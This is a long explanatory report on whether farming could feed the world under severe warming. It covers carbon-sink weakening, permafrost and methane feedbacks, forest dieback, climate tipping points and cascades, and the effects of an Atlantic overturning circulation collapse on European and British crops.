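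The strongest argument that farming could cope is that half of today's crop calories don't end up as food. If people ate every crop calorie directly, today's harvest would provide about 5,000 kilocalories a day for each of ten billion people, compared with an emergency ration of 2,100. In theory, the harvest could fall by almost 60 per cent and still feed everyone. The real limit is lower, because people waste some food and couldn't eat everything that livestock do, but it still leaves room for a large fall.

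Hultgren and colleagues estimate a loss of about 6 per cent per degree. If losses rose linearly from the climate of 2001–2010, they would reach 19 per cent at 4 °C above the late nineteenth century and 31 per cent at 6 °C, both well within the limit. Better seeds would offset some of the loss. Extra carbon dioxide would too, unless strong cloud feedbacks had caused much of the warming.

Farming might not cope, because losses may grow faster than that at high temperatures. Heat would more often exceed what crops can tolerate while flowering. Rivers and aquifers would run short in the regions that most needed irrigation, and farm workers would lose hours to the heat. If each degree of warming cut the harvest by 12 per cent instead of 6, the loss at 6 °C would be 62 per cent. What remained of a harvest of today's size would not feed everyone, even if it were shared perfectly.

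At 4 °C, the loss per degree would have to be about three times the estimate to exhaust the margin, so mass starvation from a lack of crops seems unlikely. At 6 °C, double the estimated loss per degree would be enough, and no observations can show whether assuming that much is too pessimistic. Any confident claim that the world could or couldn't feed itself at 6 °C therefore relies on a long extrapolation.

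The margin also exists only for the world as a whole. At 4 to 6 °C, the best remaining farmland would be in Canada, Russia, northern Europe and other cool or well-watered places, while most people would live in the tropics and subtropics. They could eat only if northern countries grew far more than they needed and sold the surplus every year, and if hundreds of millions of former farmers could earn the money to buy it some other way.

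## How much could thawing permafrost, dying forests and other tipping points add?

Clouds and water vapour affect how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide. Warming can also raise the amount of carbon dioxide, because soils, forests and seas constantly exchange carbon with the air. The air now holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, and soils in the northern permafrost region hold well over 1,400 billion.

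The IPCC finds that warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon emissions, by 1.0 to 2.3 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a midpoint of 1.65 °C. This ratio can convert any release of carbon into degrees of warming, and it already allows for the share that land and sea absorb. It works well up to about 2 °C of warming and is rougher beyond that.

### The carbon that land and sea absorb

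Between 2010 and 2019, plants and soils took up 31 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emitted, and the ocean took up 23 per cent. When the air holds more carbon dioxide, plants grow faster and the sea dissolves more of the gas. Warming works against both sinks because microbes break down dead plants faster in warm soil, drought stunts or kills trees, and warm water holds less gas.

Friedlingstein, Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget*, measured this effect by running models of land and sea twice, once with the actual climate and once with an unchanging one. Over the past decade, climate change made the land sink 23 per cent smaller and the ocean sink 6 per cent smaller. Since 1960, the two sinks have absorbed about 30 billion tonnes less carbon than they would have without climate change, which by the rule above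 has added 0.05 °C of warming. In South-East Asia and large parts of South America, tropical forests now release more carbon than they absorb, because of deforestation combined with climate change.

The land sink then nearly vanished in 2023 and 2024. Ke, Ciais and colleagues (2024), in *Low latency carbon budget analysis reveals a large decline*, estimated that land absorbed only 0.44 billion tonnes in 2023, after subtracting losses from deforestation, compared with an average of 2.04 billion for 2010–2022. Fires in Canada released 0.58 billion tonnes, and a drought in the Amazon caused the loss of another 0.31 billion. In 2024, the land lost about a billion tonnes according to vegetation models, but was roughly in balance according to estimates from satellite measurements of carbon dioxide.

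The land sink recovered in 2025, after some scientists had wondered whether it had collapsed for good. Ciais, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Low latency global carbon budget reveals strong land sink recovery in 2025*, put the net uptake at 2.36 billion tonnes, well above the 2015–2022 average. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), a research network's yearly account of emissions and sinks, gives a similar net figure of 2.4 billion tonnes, with 3.6 billion taken up and 1.2 billion released by deforestation and other land use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) calls the 2025 sink the highest on record, but the uncertainty is 0.9 billion tonnes, so the sink could have been no larger than in other good years.

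Much of the regained carbon is in leaves and litter, and the next drought could release it again. The Global Carbon Budget team expects the current El Niño to weaken the sink in 2027. Recovery was less complete in the north, where burned forests can take a century to regrow.

One bad year has a tiny effect on temperature. In 2024 the land absorbed about 2 billion tonnes less carbon than usual, which added 0.003 °C. If the land absorbed nothing on balance from now until 2100, the shortfall would reach about 120 billion tonnes and add roughly 0.2 °C. The IPCC instead projects that the land and ocean sinks will both keep growing this century but take up a smaller share of emissions, and that under very high emissions the land will become a source of carbon after 2100. Most projections already include some weakening of the sinks, so it doesn't add to the central estimates of warming the way permafrost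 does.

### What happens when permafrost thaws?

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year, preserving the remains of plants that grew thousands of years ago because microbes can't digest them frozen. Soils in the northern permafrost region hold 1,460 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it reached the air, the rule would give about 2.5 °C of extra warming, which is why so many catastrophe scenarios include permafrost.

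Most of the thaw is gradual. The layer that thaws each summer gets a little deeper and stays thawed longer, and microbes release carbon dioxide from it, or methane where the soil is waterlogged. Abrupt thaw happens where the ground contains a lot of ice. When the ice melts, the surface collapses, forming a lake or causing a landslide, and exposes soil that gradual thaw would take far longer to reach. Abrupt thaw could account for up to half of the total greenhouse gas release, according to studies the IPCC cites.

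The IPCC estimates that by 2100 permafrost will release 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide for each 1 °C of global warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. For 3 °C of warming, the calculation is

extra warming = 3 °C × 18 billion tonnes per °C × 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.09 °C

The low end of the range adds about 0.01 °C and the high end 0.2 °C. In the central case, the release averages around 0.7 billion tonnes a year over the rest of the century, which is 6 per cent of what people emit now and roughly as much as the European Union emits from fossil fuels.

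This calculation leaves out several things that would make the total larger:

- **Methane.** The IPCC's estimate of permafrost methane is equivalent to another 0.7 to 7.3 billion tonnes of carbon per 1 °C, which adds up to 0.04 °C.
- **Abrupt thaw and fire.** Woodwell Climate's *Review of permafrost science in IPCC's AR6 WG1* criticises the IPCC range for excluding ground collapse and the effect of wildfires, which burn off the mossy layer that insulates frozen soil. If abrupt thaw doubled the release, the high end would be 0.4 °C.
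- **Later centuries.** Thaw lags behind warming, and under high emissions the models show much larger losses between 2100 and 2300.

Other estimates are higher, but of the same order of magnitude. Cui and Ji (2025) calculate that permafrost would lose 72 billion tonnes of carbon if warming stabilised at 2 °C. That loss is twice the IPCC's central rate per degree and converts to 0.12 °C of extra warming. Global Tipping Points' *Permafrost* (2023) gives a range of 0.05 to 0.7 °C by 2100, with the top figure for high emissions.

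Permafrost emissions sound more alarming when researchers express them as a share of the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. *What changes for climate targets when permafrost emissions are included?* describes a model in which abrupt thaw and wildfire cut the remaining budget by about a quarter in one case. But the budget for 1.5 °C is now only 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 41 billion tonnes of carbon. A quarter of that would add less than 0.02 °C of warming, which makes a strict target harder to meet but doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely.

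### Methane under the sea

Methane hydrate is a kind of ice with methane trapped inside it, found mostly in sediment under the sea. *Carbon and Other Biogeochemical Cycles*, an older IPCC chapter, gives ranges for Arctic hydrates that add up to between 35 and 365 billion tonnes of methane. The atmosphere contains about 5 billion tonnes. Methane is a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide while it lasts, so a sudden release of even a tenth of the larger figure would be a disaster.

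Most specialists think such a release is very unlikely this century. As the IPCC (2007) explains, high pressure and low temperature keep hydrates stable. Deep water warms slowly, and the heat then takes decades to centuries to spread down through the sediment. Melting hydrate also absorbs heat, which slows further melting. Microbes in the sediment consume much of the methane that escapes, and more dissolves as it rises through deep water, where other microbes turn it into carbon dioxide.

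The end of the last ice age provides a test of how much methane warming can release from ancient stores such as hydrates. This methane has a different isotopic signature from methane made by modern wetlands, so scientists can tell the two apart in air bubbles in Antarctic ice. They found that ancient stores released no more than 19 million tonnes a year as the planet warmed. Human activity now releases more than 330 million tonnes a year.

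The main worry is the shallow seabed off Siberia, where the water is only tens of metres deep and offers less protection. Estimates of its methane emissions run from 3 to 17 million tonnes a year, but the upper half of that range doesn't fit measurements of methane in Arctic air. In 2013 Whiteman, Hope and Wadhams estimated the economic cost of a hypothetical burst of 50 billion tonnes from this seabed between 2015 and 2025. Such a burst would have roughly doubled the methane in the atmosphere in its first year. The concentration has instead kept rising by less than 1 per cent a year.

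The IPCC considers it very unlikely (a chance below 10 per cent) that methane hydrates will cause a detectable change in greenhouse gas levels this century. A catastrophic burst would be far less likely.

### Forests, fires and wetlands

Trees in the Amazon draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves, and the moisture falls as rain on forest further west. When drought, fire or clearing removes trees, the forest downwind gets less rain and burns more easily. Past some point, the losses could continue by themselves until much of the forest became degraded woodland or savanna. Researchers call this process Amazon dieback.

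Scientists disagree about how close tropical forests are to a dieback threshold. The IPCC judged in 2021 that climate change alone is unlikely to destroy tropical forest on a large scale, partly because newer models with a realistic mix of tree species show less dieback than older ones. Romanou, Hegerl and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points*, accept that most climate models leave out this diversity. But the models also leave out many tree deaths from drought and probably underestimate the largest fires, and Romanou and colleagues think the threshold is more likely to be lower than current estimates than higher. Much of the dispute is about deforestation, because a forest that loggers and ranchers have already broken up needs less warming to cross the threshold.

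Amazon dieback would release perhaps 75 billion tonnes of carbon over a century or so. By the rule, that is 0.12 °C.

Further north, the boreal forest is retreating at its southern edge because of fire and logging, while trees spread into the tundra by up to 4 kilometres a decade. It is hard to predict whether the net effect will be warming or cooling. A dying forest releases carbon, but it also exposes snow, which reflects far more sunlight than dark conifers do. New trees in the tundra absorb carbon but cover the snow.

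Wildfire probably amplifies warming, but the IPCC has only medium confidence in this and very low confidence in estimates of how much. Older climate models that include wildfire project that fires will release 8 to 58 per cent more carbon in future. Canada's fires in 2023 burned about 185,000 square kilometres, more than two and a half times the previous record, and released enough carbon to warm the planet by 0.001 °C. Forests will reabsorb some of that carbon as they regrow. Fire would matter globally only if such years became normal in several regions at once.

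Microbes in the oxygen-poor soil of wetlands produce methane, and they produce it faster as the soil warms. The IPCC estimates that for each 1 °C of warming, the extra methane and nitrous oxide from all natural sources, including methane from permafrost, causes as much further warming as emitting 5 to 18 billion tonnes of carbon as CO2. At 3 °C of warming, this would add 0.02 to 0.09 °C.

Some other processes that climate models omit would cool the planet. For example, plants in a warmer world may give off more of the gases that form a reflective haze. climatetippingpoints.info's *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (2021) quotes the IPCC's allowance for all of these extra feedbacks together as 26 ± 97 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide per 1 °C of further warming. As the world warms from 1.4 to 3 °C, that would change the temperature by between −0.05 and +0.09 °C.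 On the IPCC's figures, the omitted feedbacks could therefore cancel each other out.

### Where are the thresholds?

These estimates mostly assume that releases grow steadily with warming, which would not hold if a tipping point were crossed. *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) provides the standard list of tipping points. It draws on a literature review to estimate how much warming would tip each of sixteen parts of the Earth system. The table gives the estimates for those most relevant to temperature or farming.

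| Part of the Earth system | Threshold in °C (range) | Typical time to play out | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years | +0.13 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 200 years | +0.04 °C per 1 °C of warming by 2100 |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 (1.5–3.0) | 200 years | +0.08 °C |
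| Low-lying basins of East Antarctica | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 years | +0.1 to +0.2 °C |
| Widespread permafrost collapse | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 years | +0.2 to +0.4 °C |
| Boreal forest, southern dieback | 4.0 (1.4–5.0) | 100 years | −0.18 °C |
| Boreal forest, northern expansion | 4.0 (1.5–7.2) | 100 years | +0.14 °C |
| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 years | −0.5 °C |
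| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 years | +0.6 °C |

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 researchers, revised some of these figures. It lowered the threshold for tropical coral reefs from 1.5 to 1.2 °C of warming, which the planet has already passed. The Global Tipping Points project now considers widespread Amazon dieback a risk below 2 °C if deforestation continues. Parts of the polar ice sheets may also have passed their tipping points.

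A rough sum of the last column suggests that tipping points add little to moderate warming but could make severe warming distinctly worse. If the planet reached 3 °C and everything with a threshold at or below that level tipped, the extra warming would be about 0.4 °C, more than half of it from ice sheets over thousands of years. At 4 °C, the Amazon, the permafrost and the boreal forest would tip too. The extra warming would then total about 1 °C, using the higher figures and leaving out the AMOC, and most of it would come within a century or two.

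### Can one tipping point set off another?

A tipping cascade is a sequence in which one change pushes another past its threshold. Ripple and colleagues describe a possible cascade in which meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, the tropical rain belts shift, parts of the Amazon dry out, and the dying forest releases carbon, which adds to warming and melts more ice.

Wunderling and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*, simulated such chains with a simple model of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon. In simplified form, each of the four follows the equation

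dx/dt = (−x³ + x + 0.385 × T/T* + K) / τ

where x is close to −1 while the element is intact and close to +1 once it has tipped. T is global warming, T* is the element's threshold, τ sets how slowly it responds, and K is the push from other elements that have tipped. With no push, the intact state disappears when T reaches T*. With a push of 0.1, it disappears at about three quarters of T*, so a threshold of 4 °C would fall to 3 °C. A slow element can also survive a short period above its threshold, because it doesn't have time to tip before the planet cools again.

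The team ran the model many times with different thresholds and strengths of interaction. Letting temperature temporarily overshoot its final level raised the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent compared with no overshoot. This is a relative increase, so a 10 per cent risk would rise to about 17 per cent.

The result depends on interaction strengths that come largely from expert judgement, and even the direction of some interactions is uncertain. In their supplement, Ripple and colleagues cite recent evidence that a weaker AMOC would offset some of the drying in the southern Amazon, which undermines part of their example. They also cite simulations in which meltwater from West Antarctica helps to stabilise the AMOC, although most known interactions are destabilising.

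Temperature is also an input to this model, so it can simulate one element tipping another, but not tipping elements heating the planet by themselves, which the hothouse idea requires.

### The hothouse argument

The idea comes from *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Rockström and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that beyond some level of warming, possibly as low as 2 °C, feedbacks and tipping cascades would carry the planet to a much hotter climate whatever people then did about emissions. Steffen and colleagues noted that the planet has been no more than about 2 °C warmer than pre-industrial levels in the past 1.2 million years, so there is no recent example of a hotter climate that stayed stable.

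Ripple and colleagues, again including Rockström, updated the argument in 2026. They distinguish a hothouse state, a possible far future with sustained extreme heat and seas many metres higher, from a hothouse trajectory, the path towards that state past a point of no return. People could therefore commit the planet to the hothouse state within decades, although it would take far longer to arrive. They don't claim that this has happened or give a probability. They argue that governments should cut emissions faster to stay away from the thresholds, because it is uncertain where those thresholds lie.

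The estimates give little support to a point of no return near 2 °C, though the argument for caution is reasonable. Steffen and colleagues themselves estimated that at 2 °C of warming the feedbacks they examined would add about 0.5 °C by 2100, and half of that came from weaker land and ocean sinks, which most projections already include. Rockström told Inside Climate News (*Accelerated Global Warming Could Lock Earth Into a Hothouse Future*) that the planet might get stuck at 4 to 6 °C. If current policies lead to 2.8 °C, then by the rule, carbon feedbacks would have to add about 730 billion tonnes of carbon to bring warming to even 4 °C. That is slightly more than people emitted between 1850 and 2019. The IPCC's highest estimate for permafrost at 3 °C is 123 billion tonnes, and the Amazon might add 75 billion.

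Permafrost thaw is also far too weak a feedback to sustain warming by itself. For each degree of warming, permafrost releases enough carbon dioxide to cause only about another 0.03 °C. Runaway warming would require each degree to cause at least one more.

Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, objected in 2018 that Steffen and colleagues had offered no new modelling to show a threshold at 2 °C, and that the changes they described would take centuries or longer. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC similarly judged that possible abrupt changes in the carbon cycle would very likely affect greenhouse gas levels this century less than the choice of how much to emit. It still expects warming to roughly stop when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero.

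The hothouse argument is stronger for higher temperatures and longer periods. At 4 °C of warming, tipping points could add about another degree, and if climate sensitivity is high, each tonne of carbon released would cause more warming. Ice sheets could keep shrinking for thousands of years after emissions stop. This evidence doesn't rule out a self-sustaining hothouse, but one would require feedbacks several times larger than any measured so far.

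### What the changes would do to farms

In a typical case, these feedbacks add 0.1 to 0.3 °C by 2100. At Hultgren and colleagues' rate of a 6 per cent loss per degree, the extra heat would reduce the world's harvest by less than 2 per cent. Some tipping points would do more damage by changing water supplies.

The Amazon matters most for world trade in crops. Winds carry moisture from the forest west to the Andes, which deflect it south over the farmland of southern Brazil, Paraguay and northern Argentina. Roughly a fifth of the rain there comes from the Amazon. If the forest died back, the grass and crops that replaced it would still release some water, but less than the forest does, especially in the dry season. Many Brazilian farmers sow soybeans when the rains start, then fit in a crop of maize before the rains end. If the rainy season became a few weeks shorter, the maize would often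 fail.

If the Amazon forest tipped, the full effect would take about a century to develop, though deforestation can dry out nearby farmland much sooner. Brazil grows about 40 per cent of the world's soybeans, most of which are fed to animals. A slow decline in its soybean harvest would therefore raise meat prices before it left people short of calories.

Glaciers are a useful reserve for irrigation because they melt fastest in hot, dry weather, when crops need water most. As they shrink, the rivers they feed carry more water at first and less later. In many Asian river basins, this meltwater will probably peak around the middle of this century. *Importance of snow and glacier meltwater for agriculture on the Indo-Gangetic Plain* (Biemans et al., 2019) found that 129 million farmers on the plain depend substantially on melting snow and ice, and that this water grows enough food for about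 38 million people. Losing it would be a disaster for parts of Pakistan, where little rain falls before the monsoon, but that food is less than half a per cent of the world's supply. Reservoirs and crops that need less water could make up for some of the loss.

Collapsing ice sheets would eventually drown the great rice-growing deltas, including those of the Mekong and the Ganges, but the metres of sea-level rise required would take at least centuries. By 2100 the sea will probably be about half a metre higher under moderate emissions, although the IPCC can't rule out a much larger rise if the ice sheets break up quickly. Salt water reaches the fields long before the sea covers them, and many farmers in the Mekong delta have already given up a rice crop to raise shrimp. Parts of that delta are also sinking several times faster than the sea is rising, mostly because people pump out the groundwater.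 Over the next few decades, pumping less would protect more rice land there than slowing the loss of Antarctic ice.

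## What would happen to farming if the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed?

A collapse of the AMOC would harm farming by moving heat and rain around. Some farmland would become colder, some drier and some wetter, even if the planet's average temperature hardly changed. Thawing permafrost and dying forests, by contrast, would harm farming mostly by adding to global warming.

### How the circulation works

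Warm, salty water flows north through the Atlantic near the surface. In the far north it loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks. The cold water then flows south thousands of metres down, and winds over the Southern Ocean help to pull it back up. Keating reports in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* that the flow off Florida has averaged about 17 sverdrups (17 million cubic metres of water a second) since 2004. This water carries heat north at roughly sixty times the rate at which humanity uses energy. The Gulf Stream is only one part of the system, and it would keep flowing if the overturning circulation collapsed, because winds drive most of the Gulf Stream.

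Warming weakens the AMOC in two ways. Warmer air takes less heat from the sea, so the surface water stays lighter. Rain and melting ice also dilute the salt water, which makes it lighter. The salt feedback then amplifies any weakening, because a slower AMOC brings less salt north, so the northern water becomes even fresher and sinks less. A slower AMOC also brings less heat north, which cools the water there and makes it denser, but this dampening effect is smaller.

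The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that the salt feedback can give the circulation two stable states. In a simplified version of Stommel's model, let q be the strength of the flow, with 1 as its strength when no extra fresh water enters the north. Let F be the supply of extra fresh water, in suitable units. The flow is steady when it flushes out fresh water as fast as it arrives, which requires

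F = q × (1 − q)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 0.5. As F rises from zero to half of that maximum, the flow falls only to 0.85. At 90 per cent of the maximum, it is still 0.66. Just past the maximum, no strong flow is possible, and the circulation collapses from half its original strength. In this version, it can't restart until the extra fresh water has disappeared completely.

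These numbers are only an illustration, because the real ocean has winds, eddies and changing temperatures. But they show why a modest weakening of the AMOC would be poor evidence that it is safe from collapse.

### What counts as a collapse?

The AMOC weakens when less water flows, and it could weaken a great deal and then recover. It tips when feedbacks sustain the decline by themselves. Many modellers define full collapse, the end of that decline, as a flow below 6 Sv. According to Keating, going from tipping to full collapse could take a century or more. René van Westen, an oceanographer at Utrecht University, gives the example of a simulated AMOC that still carries 12 Sv in 2100 but is already collapsing.

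Many disputes about the likelihood of collapse arise partly because people mean different ones of these events. For example, the IPCC's 2021 assessment expressed "medium confidence" that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. The IPCC used "abrupt" to mean within about three decades, so the statement doesn't cover an AMOC that passes its tipping point in 2070 and finishes collapsing in 2170.

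Other writers often misquote this judgement. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) and *Looking to the (far) future of climate projection* both say the 2021 assessment called a collapse this century "very unlikely" (a chance of 10 per cent or less), but that phrase comes from a 2019 IPCC report on the oceans. "Medium confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and how well experts agree, and doesn't translate into a percentage.

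### What can measurements show?

Moored instruments off Florida recorded a flow of 18 to 19 Sv in 2004–2008 and 15 to 17 Sv in 2011–2020. Much of the drop came from a few years of unusual winds. Keating cites an estimate that scientists will need data until at least 2033 to separate warming's effect from natural swings. ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) describes a consistent decline at four sets of instruments on the western side of the ocean, but the flow on the eastern side has strengthened.

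In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams et al., 2026) reports that the experts broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, and that twenty years of measurements are not enough to show that it already has. They disagreed most about whether it has weakened since 1850. The evidence that it has comes largely from a patch of the North Atlantic that cooled while the rest of the world warmed. Some participants think a slower AMOC explains the patch, while others think winds, clouds and air pollution could have caused much of the cooling.

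The participants also thought the evidence for a complete AMOC collapse during the last ice age is weaker than scientists used to believe, though the circulation almost certainly changed in strength. This matters because the ice-age episodes are the main real-world precedent for a collapse.

### Can statistics give a date?

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the AMOC would tip from records of sea surface temperature between 1870 and 2020. They took the temperature of the cool patch and subtracted twice the global average, to remove the effect of global warming. They treated the result, X, as a measure of the AMOC's strength and assumed that it follows

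dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

where dB is random noise of size σ, and A and m are constants. The quantity λ starts below zero and rises as the climate changes. While it is negative, X returns to a stable value after each random disturbance. The speed of return is proportional to the square root of the distance between λ and zero, so recovery slows as λ rises and the random swings grow. When three quarters of that distance has gone, X recovers at half its original speed and its variance has doubled. At zero the stable value vanishes and the AMOC tips.

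The swings in the record have indeed grown. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ has been rising in a straight line since about 1924, and extended the line to zero. Their best estimate for tipping is 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. (Many later writers quote 2025 to 2095 instead, which doesn't match the paper's current text.)

The dates are much less certain than that range suggests. When the pair subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the best estimate moved to 2123 and the range to 2075–2288. The calculation also assumes that the cool patch tracks the AMOC, that the AMOC has a tipping point of this kind, and that λ will keep rising steadily. The experts at the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that such early-warning statistics are not yet fit for real-world use, partly because of the serious risk of false alarms. Niklas Boers, who has published influential work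 on AMOC warning signals, told Keating that the AMOC has moved closer to a possible tipping point but nobody can predict the date.

### What do the climate models show?

Climate models consistently project that the AMOC will weaken, but they differ on how much. Under moderate emissions (SSP2-4.5), the average projection is a 32 per cent decline by the end of the century, plus or minus 37 percentage points. In April 2026 Portmann and three colleagues published a much narrower estimate, which ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) gives as 42 to 58 per cent.

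Portmann and colleagues looked for features of today's ocean that go with a large future decline of the circulation in the models, then applied the pattern to real measurements. The main correction came from surface salinity in the South Atlantic, which many models get wrong. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), the team chose their statistical method by leaving out each model in turn, predicting its future decline from the others, and keeping the method with the smallest errors. This is a sensible test, but it only shows that the method can predict the results of other models. If all the models share a fault, the real decline could fall outside the estimated range. David Thornalley, one of the organisers of the June workshop, made a similar point to Live Science, in *'Nations need to prepare now'*.

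Another team also used measurements to correct the models, but their 2025 study in *Nature Geoscience*, which Keating summarises, projects a weakening of only 18 to 43 per cent, even under very high emissions. Higher emissions should produce a larger decline, so the two results disagree by more than the difference between their percentages. If the AMOC initially carried 17 Sv, it would still carry 7 to 10 Sv in 2100 under Portmann and colleagues' projection and 10 to 14 Sv under the other team's, so neither projects a full collapse.

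Most simulations stop in 2100, so what happens afterwards is less clear. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined those that continue, and the AMOC later shut down in 67 per cent of runs under very high emissions, 30 per cent under moderate emissions and 25 per cent under low emissions. These are shares of a small set of related models, so they aren't probabilities, but they make it hard to dismiss an eventual collapse as remote. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who worked on that study, has said the risk could now be above 50 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in earlier estimates. That is one expert's judgement, and others at the workshop would put it much lower.

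The best evidence for a more resilient AMOC comes from *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 34 climate models in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, along with experiments that added huge amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. Water that rises there has to sink somewhere else, and in the models too little of it sank in the Pacific for sinking in the Atlantic to stop. They conclude that the AMOC is unlikely to fall below 6 Sv this century.

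This is good evidence against a complete shutdown by 2100, but it is less reassuring for farmers, who depend on how much heat the AMOC carries. At 7 Sv the AMOC would not have collapsed by this definition, yet Europe would have lost much of the heat it used to receive from it.

### Does the speed of warming matter?

Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the AMOC's tipping point at about 4 °C of warming. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that no single temperature marks the tipping point, because it depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises. In their climate model, the AMOC stayed strong up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but began to collapse at about 2 °C when it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year. Over the past decade, carbon dioxide has actually risen by 2.6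 parts per million a year.

When warming is slow, the deep ocean has time to warm along with the surface, so surface water can still become dense enough to sink. More evaporation also makes the Atlantic saltier, and retreating sea ice exposes more water to the cold air. When warming is fast, the surface becomes lighter long before the water below does. If this is right, slowing emissions would reduce the risk even if the planet eventually reached the same temperature.

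The result depends on a large adjustment to the model. Its AMOC is probably too stable, so van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 Sv of fresh water throughout to correct for this. The model's AMOC collapses without any warming at about 0.5 Sv, so the circulation they tested was already close to collapse. When they added only 0.18 Sv, the AMOC recovered under moderate emissions. The dependence on speed is physically plausible, but the 2 °C figure could easily be wrong.

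The experts at the workshop had wider doubts about experiments that trigger a collapse by adding fresh water. The amounts added are often far larger than Greenland could supply, and in a warming world the AMOC may weaken mainly because the sea loses less heat to the air. The experts recommended looking for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide instead. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* supports this. In its simulations, realistic amounts of meltwater, reaching 0.09 Sv by 2100 under very high emissions, make little difference to how suddenly the AMOC changes or whether it can recover.

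Nearly everything researchers know about how a collapse would affect climate and crops also comes from experiments with added fresh water. The cause of the collapse probably matters less for these effects than for the likelihood of a collapse, but the experiments tend to make the AMOC collapse too quickly.

### Colder winters in Europe

*Looking to the (far) future of climate projection* cites a climate model in which a collapse cools Europe by 3 to 8 °C and North America by 1 to 3 °C. The cooling could be fast. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, an earlier study by van Westen's team, parts of Europe cool by more than 3 °C per decade, about ten times the current rate of global warming. But these figures are for a climate without global warming, which would offset some of the cooling.

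At 3 °C of global warming, Europe might be about 4.5 °C warmer than in the nineteenth century, because land warms faster than the sea. An AMOC collapse that cooled it by 3 to 8 °C would leave it between 1.5 °C warmer and 3.5 °C colder than in the nineteenth century. This rough sum is too pessimistic, because ordinary climate projections already include some weakening of the AMOC. In an abstract in EGU's *AMOC changes and impacts on physical, biogeochemical, and societal systems* (2026), Alastrué de Asenjo and Schaumann estimate that parts of Europe could become colder than before industrialisation by 2100 if the AMOC weakens a lot and emissions are low. If emissions continue, most regions would stay warmer than before industrialisation unless the weakening were extreme.

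A 2025 study that Keating describes found that winter cold extremes could approach −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo under moderate emissions and a full AMOC collapse. In another EGU abstract, Ma and colleagues used the actual winds of recent years to simulate the same weather with a weaker AMOC and with none. The coldest winter days became more than 6 °C colder in several north-western capitals, while hot summer days generally became rarer.

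Cold winters alone would not end farming in Europe. The Canadian prairies have much colder winters than London would have after a collapse, and farmers there sow wheat in spring and harvest it in late summer. But spring wheat usually yields less than the winter wheat that British, French and German farmers grow now, and a late frost could kill early-sown crops. Farmers would also have spent decades preparing for heat, so varieties bred for hot summers and early sowing could be unsuitable if the AMOC collapsed. Much of the farmland that warming had opened up in Scandinavia could become too cold again.

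### Britain without its arable land

In the best-known study of the effects on farming, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) combined climate projections with a model of how British farmers choose between crops and livestock as the profits from each change. Farmers Weekly's *Crop yields could plummet if vital ocean current collapses* reports that they assumed a "fast and early" collapse, which left Britain 3.4 °C colder and cut growing-season rainfall by more than 123 millimetres. Land suitable for arable farming fell from 32 to 7 per cent of the country.

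Lack of rain was the main problem, and irrigation could in principle save much of the arable land. But Ecohustler's *Atlantic circulation collapse could cut British crop farming* quotes the team's conclusion that the water and money required "appear to be prohibitive". The team compared the cost with the value of the crops at ordinary prices. If grain became several times more expensive, more irrigation would pay for itself, but farmers would still need to find enough water.

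The net value of British farming would fall by £346 million a year, or about 10 per cent. This is a much smaller fall than that in arable area, because much of the land would become pasture and farmers would still earn money from cattle and sheep. Britain's food supply would suffer far more than farm incomes, since a hectare of wheat feeds many more people than a hectare of grass. Britain harvests roughly 20 million of the world's 3,000 million tonnes of cereals a year, so losing three quarters of the British harvest would cut the global total by only half a per cent.

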